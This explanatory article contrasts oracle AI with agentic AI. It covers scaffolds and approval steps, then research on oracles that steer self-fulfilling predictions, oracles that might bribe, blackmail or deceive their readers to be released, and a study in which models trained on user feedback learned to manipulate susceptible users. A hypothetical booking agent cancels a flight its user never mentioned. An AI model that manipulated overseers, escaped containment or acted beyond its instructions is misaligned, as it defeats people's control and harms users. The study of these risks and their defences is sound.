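# Oracle AI and agentic AI: how systems that answer questions differ from systems that act, in risk and in public reaction

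## What is the difference between an AI that answers and an AI that acts?

An oracle AI only answers questions. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and, with little human approval, takes actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. The word "oracle" entered the field through philosophers who wanted to benefit from the knowledge of a machine far more intelligent than people without letting it affect the world except through its answers. "Agent" is an older term in computer science that has recently become a product category, with companies selling agents that write software, fill in web forms and handle customer service.

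Most of those products run on the same language models that answer questions in a chat window, so the difference cannot lie in the model alone. It comes partly from the software around the model and partly from how developers trained the model, and either can change without the other.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The exception matters because an answer is itself a small act, and somebody may act on it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

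Nick Bostrom, who coined the name "oracle", later placed the oracle in a wider scheme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The researcher Katja Grace summarized that scheme for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014). In her summary, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that is not designed to behave in a goal-directed way. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who argued for building "tool AI", gave the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it while the driver does the driving.

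These classes overlap because an oracle is defined by its output and a tool by its lack of a goal. A pocket calculator, for example, is both a narrow oracle and a tool. Bostrom thought that the difference between genies and sovereigns was small, and that each class could more or less emulate the others. An oracle can serve as a genie if someone asks it for a plan and then carries the plan out, and a genie ordered only to answer questions is acting as an oracle.

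Most of today's AI agents are genies in this sense. They take an order, carry it out and wait for the next one. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that a genie's orders have limited scope and that it can ask the user questions before and during the job. Some business software is closer to a sovereign, since an incoming email or a database change starts it and it runs without human involvement. Grace points out that even an AI doing an ordinary office job, without taking over the world, would be a sovereign.

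Bostrom thought a genie seemed more dangerous than an oracle. Owners who plan to confine a genie physically might do better to ask it for blueprints and do the building themselves. But he did not think it was obvious how to rank the classes by safety. An oracle can work exactly as intended and still serve a bad purpose, because it answers whoever controls it.

### How one language model can be either

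A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages in which developers make one. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its internal connections whenever it predicts badly. The examples exist before training starts, so the model's outputs cannot change them.

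Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces an output, the procedure scores it, and behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The score may reflect what people preferred, or a program may check whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. On a long task, the model may take dozens of actions before it receives any reward, and the reward depends on how the task turned out. This training makes outputs more likely because of what they led to, which is one way a system can acquire something like a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that tuning it to follow instructions and rewarding it for answers people like typically make it so.

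A plain chatbot takes in the user's text, outputs a reply and stops. To turn the same model into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model. The scaffold gives the model a task, a list of tools and the format for requesting each one. If the model's output contains a request in the right format, for instance to open a web page, the scaffold opens the page, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. This loop runs until the model outputs a final message or the scaffold reaches a limit. Memory is a set of notes that the scaffold saves and feeds back to the model later. Permissions are rules about which requests the scaffold carries out at once and which it holds until a person approves them.

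The model inside an agent therefore produces text, just as the model inside a chatbot does, but in an agent a program executes some of that text as commands. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold can produce goal-directed behaviour even from a model that has only been pretrained. At each turn the scaffold writes the goal into the input, and the model outputs what a person with that goal would probably have written.

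The newer "reasoning" models generate pages of intermediate steps before they answer, but this alone does not make them agents. A model that works through a mathematics problem this way and then prints a solution is still answering a question.

Where, then, does a chatbot with a few tools become an agent? Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a working rule in order to decide which products to catalogue, and theirs has four parts:

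- The system does most of a task on its own, though it may still need a person for critical decisions.
- It can take a high-level objective and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- It can change things as well as read them, which in practice means write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
- It copes with vague instructions and with new tasks.

Thirty of the 95 candidate products met the index's criteria. Chatbots that search the web did not count as browser agents, because they mainly retrieve and summarise information. The index also grades autonomy by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. A single product can cover much of that range. ChatGPT Agent, for example, can hold an ordinary conversation and take actions on websites in the same chat window. Staufer and colleagues worry that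 users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions.

### A cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight from Denver to Boston, and she has a meeting in Boston at two the next afternoon.

She describes the problem to a chatbot with web search, and it finds two flights. Her own airline has one at six in the morning that lands at noon, at no extra cost. A rival has a non-refundable one late tonight for $340. The chatbot recommends the morning flight and drafts a note to her hotel. Nothing has happened yet outside the chat window. She opens the airline's app, finds the flight, accepts it and sends the note. Because she carries out each step herself, she checks the chatbot's work as she goes. If it had invented the morning flight, she would have found out in the app and lost a few minutes.

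She would not catch every wrong answer. If the chatbot wrongly told her that her airline would reimburse the rival's fare, and she bought the ticket on that basis, she would lose $340. The airline could fairly point out that she made the purchase herself.

Now suppose she uses an agent with access to her email, her airline account and a stored card. She types that she must be in Boston by one o'clock and will pay up to $400. The agent finds the cancellation notice in her inbox, searches for flights, and buys a seat on the rival's late flight, which lands earlier and falls within her budget. Then it cancels the old booking to claim a refund, and emails the hotel. Cancelling the whole booking is a bad mistake, because it was a round trip and the agent has given up her seat home. Her instruction did not mention the return flight.

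Whether she catches the error in time depends on where the scaffold stops for approval. If it asks before every step, she sees a request to cancel the whole booking and can refuse. If it asks only about payments, she approves the $340 and the scaffold cancels the booking without asking her. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents that ask for approval tend to do so only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. ChatGPT Agent required approval at checkout. Comet, a browser agent made by Perplexity, ran on its own once started, and the user had no easy way to steer it before it finished.

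The steps also differ in how far she can undo them. A search leaves nothing to undo, and she can correct the hotel email with another email. She can't recover the non-refundable fare, or the return seat once another passenger has bought it. A stop button helps only if she uses it before steps like these. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had no documented way.

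The traveller bears the loss first, because it is her card and her trip. It is less clear than in the chatbot's case whether she can recover anything from somebody else, because one company may have built the model, another the scaffold, and a third may run the website where the booking went wrong. Staufer and colleagues describe control over agents as fragmented in this way, with individual developers often controlling only some of the parts.

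Airlines can also decide whether an AI agent may act. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for customers (Stoltz, 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*). Menon (2026) writes in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* that the ban applies to third-party agents and also covers handling reservations. On United flights, our traveller's agent could therefore only give advice, however capable its model.

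Automated action can also come from the airline. *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026) describes how American Airlines' rebooking system has moved passengers off flights they could still have made, with no human checking its work. *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026) notes that the system had been running for three years before the complaints drew much publicity. Those passengers gave no instruction, so they had no approval step where they could catch a mistake, and they were the ones who missed the flight.

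### Three components of agency

In the flight example, answering and acting are separate, but LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency into three components.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a robot built to play chess can pick up the pieces and move them. Connecting a language model to the internet gives it many more affordances, such as running programs, looking things up in a database and emailing people.

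Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes in the world over others. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that sorts items into two classes is not if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. If its designers give one class double weight in training, the program acquires a slight preference. Here, "prefer" and "goal" describe a pattern in a system's outputs and imply nothing about consciousness or feeling.

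Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what the system knows.

LawZero gives no unit for any of these, so the placements below are rough. They assume all five systems use the same model, which holds intelligence roughly constant.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Text to one reader | Some, from training after pretraining | Reads the answer and takes every action |
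| Chatbot with web search | The same, plus reading web pages | About the same | The same |
| Research assistant that writes reports | Many searches in a row, ending in text | Higher, since it works on one question over many steps | Reads the report at the end |
| Agent that asks before each step | Accounts, files and money, each subject to a yes | Higher, since it works towards a result in the world | Approves or refuses each action |
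| Agent that does not ask | The same, with no yes required | The same | Finds out what happened |

Research assistants are hard to classify. Staufer and colleagues put "deep research" features at autonomy levels 3 to 5, which overlaps with the range for browser agents that can make purchases, yet a research assistant produces a document. A system can work for a long time without supervision and still do little except read and write. Its risk depends at least as much on what it could do in that time as on how long it runs unsupervised.

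As the last two rows show, requiring approval leaves the system's goals unchanged but reduces its affordances, because it can only propose actions. In her notes on Bostrom, Grace treats oversight and goal-directedness as separate axes, but observes that they are broadly substitutes, since a machine has less need to direct itself when a person directs it more.

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that removing any one component would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. The LawZero overview of 2026 says more cautiously that doing so "substantially reduces the associated risks". The cautious wording seems right, at least for affordances, because no useful AI lacks them entirely. Bengio and colleagues illustrate a total lack of affordances with a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. They point out that even a system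 on an isolated computer has some affordances as long as it interacts with human operators.

### Two meanings of "not an agent"

When people describe a system as "not an agent", they may mean that it can take few kinds of action or that it has no goals. These are different properties, and much confusion about oracle AI comes from conflating them.

A restricted oracle may have goals of its own, but its designers let it affect the world only through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model an oracle that receives a question and chooses one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode. At least one, labelled *e*, would eventually lead to the oracle's release, which would give it the highest possible reward, so any intelligent system in its position would choose *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose this pessimistic assumption because a design that is safe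 under it should also be safe in easier cases. Their oracle is a full reward-maximising agent whose only available action is answering.

A non-agentic predictor is a system trained to have no goals and only estimate what is true or likely. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which describe an apple's fall the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. Their proposal, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build one. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could be highly capable.

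This literature has long made the distinction. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a discussion forum, reports an early taxonomy that separates "True Oracular AIs", which have goals, from "Oracular non-AIs", which do not. The second label implies that a system without goals is not AI. If Bengio and colleagues are right that a language model fresh from pretraining has no goals, then it would not count as AI under this taxonomy, a conclusion few people would now accept.

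A system can have a goal without the ability to act on the world, or the reverse. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle has a goal but almost no ways to act. Grace describes the opposite case, an "autonomous tool" that continually reads scientific papers and writes good popular books without trying to bring about any particular result.

The two kinds of system also stop being safe in different ways. A restricted oracle stops being an oracle as soon as somebody connects it to tools, and whatever goals it has were there beforehand. A non-agentic predictor can become part of an agent without any change to its training. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user might cause this, on purpose or by accident. The user builds a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the new observations back in. The combined system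 then has a goal, although the predictor itself has not acquired one.

Developers have usually rewarded commercial chatbots for producing answers that people like, so by Bengio and colleagues' account these chatbots are already goal-directed to some degree. That makes them closer to restricted oracles than to non-agentic predictors. They lack the tools to act, but a developer can add those without retraining the model.

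## How could an AI that only answers still steer events?

A system with no tools still affects the world whenever somebody acts on its answers. Often this doesn't affect whether the answer is right, since a forecast of rain does not change the weather. But if the system forecasts that petrol will run out this weekend, drivers who read the forecast will fill their tanks early, and the pumps may run dry as a result. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true, or closer to true, because people act on it. Predictions can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of traffic on one road sends most drivers to another.

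A predictor can become more accurate by learning to predict the world better or by influencing the world to match its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these learning and steering. The worry is that training may encourage a restricted oracle to steer if its reward depends on what happens after people read its answers. An answer that pushes events in a convenient direction can then earn more reward than one that only describes them, and training makes higher-reward answers more likely.

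### Accuracy, readers and owners

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, argues that accuracy, the obvious goal to give an oracle, is hard to define. Suppose a finance minister asks whether a new tax will help the economy. A complete answer would describe millions of households, so any useful answer leaves nearly everything out, and somebody has to specify which omissions are acceptable, because an answer made up of true sentences can still mislead. Rewarding the oracle for satisfying the minister encourages pleasing answers, while rewarding it when later events match its answers encourages it to steer those events. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the usual ways of scoring forecasts give higher scores, on average, when the outcome is close to certain, so a very influential predictor gains by making the world more predictable. It could do this by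 killing people, since the dead are more predictable than the living.

People are the weak point in containing an oracle, because somebody has to read its output for it to be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke, drawing on the 2012 paper, write that a capable oracle might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its readers, or give answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it. They also mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another played its supervisor. The oracle player persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often, though this is weak evidence about machines because both players were human. Researchers have since measured how well chatbots persuade people.

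An oracle answers whoever controls it, so it gives its owners power even if it stays confined and honest. If only one government can ask which of its rivals' defences will fail, or only one trading firm can ask which bank is short of cash, that government or firm has an advantage that nobody else can check.

### A forecast that changes a company's profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a numerical example of how an answer's effect can distort the reward for giving it. An oracle predicts a company's profit, which is some baseline *b* if nobody reads the prediction. If the prediction *o* becomes public, investors and customers respond to it, and the profit becomes 0.7*b* + 0.6*o*.

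If a company has a baseline of 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the prediction is wrong because people read it. To be right, the prediction *o* must equal the profit it produces, so *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which makes both the prediction and the profit 10.5.

Whether the oracle would choose 10.5 depends on how its designers score it. They would normally use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest score, on average, for reporting what it actually expects. If *F* is the profit and *o* is the prediction, one such rule is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², and another is 2*Fo* − *o*². The first expands to −*F*² + 2*Fo* − *o*², so the two differ only by *F*². When nobody reads the prediction, the oracle has no influence over *F*, so the extra term doesn't depend on its answer, and both rules give the highest expected score to the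 same answer, 6.

Once people read the prediction, *F* depends on *o*, and the two rules reward different predictions. Under squared error, the best answer is 10.5, where the error is zero. Under the other rule, replacing *F* with 0.7*b* + 0.6*o* gives a reward of 1.4*bo* + 0.2*o*², which rises without limit as the prediction rises.

| Published prediction | Resulting profit | Squared error | Reward under 2*Fo* − *o*² |
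|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 57.6 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 110.25 |
| 25 | 19.2 | 33.64 | 335 |
| 100 | 64.2 | 1,281.64 | 2,840 |

The second rule equals *F*² minus the squared error, so it rewards high profit as well as accuracy. In this example, the reward for profit grows faster than the penalty for error. No real company's profit would follow a straight line forever, so a real oracle's best answer would be finite, but it would be at the point where hype stopped raising profit. A designer who tested both rules only on predictions that nobody read could not tell them apart.

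### Predictions that confirm themselves

Machine-learning researchers study the same effect under the name performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The paper's opening example is a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues study models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. They call a model stable if no other settings would give a lower average error on the data that its use produces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. They call a model optimal if it has the lowest average error when every model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. A search for an optimal model therefore counts the accuracy gained by changing the world, while a search for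 a stable one takes the world as given and looks only for the best fit to it.

In the profit example, 10.5 is the stable prediction, and a system can reach it without any foresight. Suppose the system predicts whatever happened last time, and the baseline stays at 6. It predicts 6 and observes 7.8, predicts 7.8 and observes 8.88, then predicts 8.88 and observes about 9.53, continuing towards 10.5. This works because each extra unit of prediction adds less than one unit of profit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles down if the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any learning method that, over time, does about as well on average as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight. Ordinary training therefore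 tends to end at self-confirming predictions, even though nobody designed it to.

A self-confirming prediction can still be a bad one to publish. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. In their formula, publishing 10%, 60% or 90% would make the true probability match the published one. All three predictions would therefore be honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

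Now suppose the newspaper rewards the AI with the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no question is equivalent to squared error. Publishing a 10% or 90% chance of a run scores 0.82 on average. The highest-scoring prediction is 100%, which averages 0.892 because publishing it raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%. The best prediction that keeps a run unlikely is about 3%, which averages only 0.844. Squared error was harmless in the profit example because the profit there involved no chance. When the outcome is uncertain, a forecaster can also reduce its expected error by making the outcome more predictable.

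Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the top-scoring prediction is sometimes not the self-confirming one, and under fairly mild conditions the two almost never coincide, except perhaps at 0% and 100%. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make the gap between them as small as a designer likes, but these rules penalize a mistake at some probabilities vastly more than the same mistake at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule closes the gap.

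Stopping the system from considering its own influence does work, at least for honesty. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines an oracle that adjusts its prediction, but not for the sake of its effect on the world. Repeated adjustments lead to a self-confirming prediction, and the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts by predicting a 55% chance of a run drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. The second forecaster helps to cause a run even though it has no incentive to do so.

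### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle, which removes the answer's influence on the outcome used to score it. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the system hides the answer from everybody. After an erasure, an automatic checker waits to see what happens, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that. The reward is *R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I*_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer *F* with the outcome *o*.

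The oracle would get no reward for an answer that persuaded a reader to release it, because it is rewarded only when no one reads its answer. For the same reason, both scoring rules from the profit example are safe again, and the best answer under either is 6.

A test of the design used 26 fictional companies with baseline profits from 25 down to 0. A small neural network predicted the profits and learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because publication raised each company's profit to 1.3 times the forecast. The published forecasts were accurate only as estimates of what profits would have been if nobody had seen them.

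Sometimes it is useful to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A city planning flood defences wants to know how many homes would flood if nobody acted on the forecast. But some answers matter only because people read them. If a teacher asks which explanation of fractions will help a pupil, a hidden explanation helps nobody, so the checker has nothing to measure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

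Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 graded answers, and people have to manage without the hidden ones. They also cannot safely ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate that and would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's prediction. The scheme also depends on a checker that the oracle cannot manipulate.

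*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a looser version of the idea in medicine. It considers an AI that predicts whether further treatment is pointless. If doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction, the patient dies, and the AI then learns from the death that its prediction was right. The article suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Like erasure, this leaves the system with less to learn from, but every patient can still get a prediction.

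### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of answers its designers have checked. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither is likely to persuade anybody to release the system. In the profit example, a list that ended at 25 would cap the runaway score at what a prediction of 25 earns.

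This design can handle questions that the counterfactual oracle can't. For example, a funder that wants to know which research project is most promising can fund the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is subjective.

An oracle that can only choose an answer from a short list can still steer events. Suppose it is asked which company's shares will do best next week, and its reward depends on where the company it picks finally ranks. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, its best answer is the company whose shares would rise most after being named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Someone has to judge in advance which questions qualify, and questions about markets and elections are doubtful cases.

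The reward must also depend on only one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. The same can happen with two oracles. Suppose each oracle can give only five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, and the designers are confident that all 32 are safe. Their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Nobody has checked the 1,024 ways the two halves can combine. If one combination is a message that would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its half. Grading the first half before asking for the second would remove that reason, but many answers, such as blueprints, can't be graded in halves.

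### Asking what would happen if

People who have to make a decision often want a forecast for each option. These conditional forecasts seem at first to avoid the problem of a prediction steering events, because a prediction influences events through what people do in response, and a conditional question fixes that response in advance.

When a decision-maker relies on an oracle's predictions to choose between options, the oracle can sometimes score better by giving a false one. Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work on decision-making. Option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports both probabilities honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the oracle's average score is −0.69. If it reports that A succeeds only 20% of the time and is honest about B, the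 decision-maker chooses B, and the average score rises to −0.56 because B usually fails and is therefore easier to predict than A. The decision-maker never tries A, so the lie isn't discovered.

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two oracles and score each one against the others. Steering people towards the more predictable option then helps every oracle equally, so none gains an advantage over the others. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer, and models that had already learned to steer unlearned it. The main proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities. Competition over scores also would not help if the oracles shared another reward, such as the release in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model.

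This is now a practical matter. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and he puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

### Evidence from forecasting and medicine

There is little evidence on whether AI forecasts already influence the events they predict. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues for training models to forecast on a large scale, lists self-fulfilling predictions among the risks that still need research.

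In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI influence on human forecasters. He first put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. People who consult different chatbots may therefore get similar wrong answers, and if they act on those answers, their actions will not cancel out.

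Spiro then compared forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus from before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at the time of the launch. The forecasts had moved towards the chatbots' answers, but after accounting for their movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that chatbots have no influence, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the chatbots, so they had little reason to defer to them. The later forecasts date from soon after the start of February 2023, when few people can have been using chatbots for forecasting.

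In prediction markets, people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast, which may also influence the outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a high price can help a candidate by coordinating supporters, or hurt the candidate by making victory look so certain that supporters stay home. But the same news moves both the price and the voters, and researchers do not yet have good methods for separating the effect of the price from the effect of the news.

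A self-fulfilling forecast can also be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The law became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

An accurate prediction can do harm when people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients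 who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates them even better than before. A hospital that monitored only how well the model separated the groups would conclude that it was a success.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model whose stated probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it is useless for deciding treatment. If the same probabilities hold in both periods, using the model has changed nobody's outcome. So a good prediction model in medicine will often become less accurate, because doctors save some of the patients it expected to die.

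### What the danger requires

The hospital's model has no goals and no representation of anyone reading its output. That kind of harm requires only that people act on the predictions. An oracle would steer events for its own reward only if that reward depended on what its answers caused, it tended to choose answers for their effects, and it could predict those effects. To escape, it would also need a reward for being free.

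A predictor could come to steer events even if developers never reward influence directly, and Hudson lists several ways this might happen. It might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or learn from historical data and keep maximising its score once its answers can affect the outcome. Developers might also keep only the models that score well, which favours any whose predictions happen to be self-fulfilling. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding an outer loop that tuned how a system learned could reveal an incentive to change its own future inputs, even though the task stayed the same.

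Today's chatbots meet these assumptions to different degrees. A model that has only been pretrained does not meet the first assumption, because its training text existed before it produced anything. (Later models learn partly from text that earlier ones influenced, but that is closer to the retraining loop than to steering.) Reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers doesn't meet it either, because no reader's reaction affects the score.

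Training on human ratings rewards a model for how its answers affect the person rating them. This gives it an incentive to please or mislead that person, but none to, say, move a market next month. Direct feedback from users makes the incentive stronger. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving normally with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such a reward can teach a model, not how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

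A forecasting system comes closest to steering events if its developers train it on how its own published forecasts turned out. Developers can avoid this by training it on questions that were settled before it saw them, or through any consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on the effects of people using its answers. Foresight is the assumption that is changing fastest, now that AI forecasters match the best humans. But predicting how the world will respond to one's own forecast is an additional skill that ordinary forecasting questions do not test.

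## What harm do question-answering systems do now?

A question-answering system can do harm even if its training never rewarded it for steering events, because someone may believe an answer and hurt themselves or another person by acting on it. Researchers can measure some of this harm by giving a chatbot to one group of people and withholding it from another. They cannot run that experiment on people in a mental-health crisis, and much of the public record on those cases consists of allegations in lawsuits.

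### Dangerous knowledge

The best chatbots outscore experts on written tests of laboratory biology, which has led to fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written tests do not measure. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025.

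Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. Everyone worked alone and without technical instruction on tasks that modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

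Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that chatbot access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

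The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models' mistakes may explain why they didn't help participants more. In the chat logs, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

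Today's models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, and better models give wrong sequences less often. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with extra tools. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which somebody working in secret would have to obtain. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

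Mathematical work does not require manual skill. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not have these weaknesses.

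Anthropic had published similar findings in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. The method itself is the hazard, so it would be just as dangerous if a system with no tools printed it on a screen as if an agent had it.

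Withholding an answer helps only until someone else finds it. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, and they have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027. They also argue that the search for weaknesses should continue, because finding them early gives defenders time to act.

### Persuasion

Experiments with real chatbots are much larger than the oracle games of the previous section, in which a few people played the part of a machine. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement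 again.

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Further training raised the effect of a small open model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Somebody who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models.

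The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

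The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making more claims in each conversation than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise.

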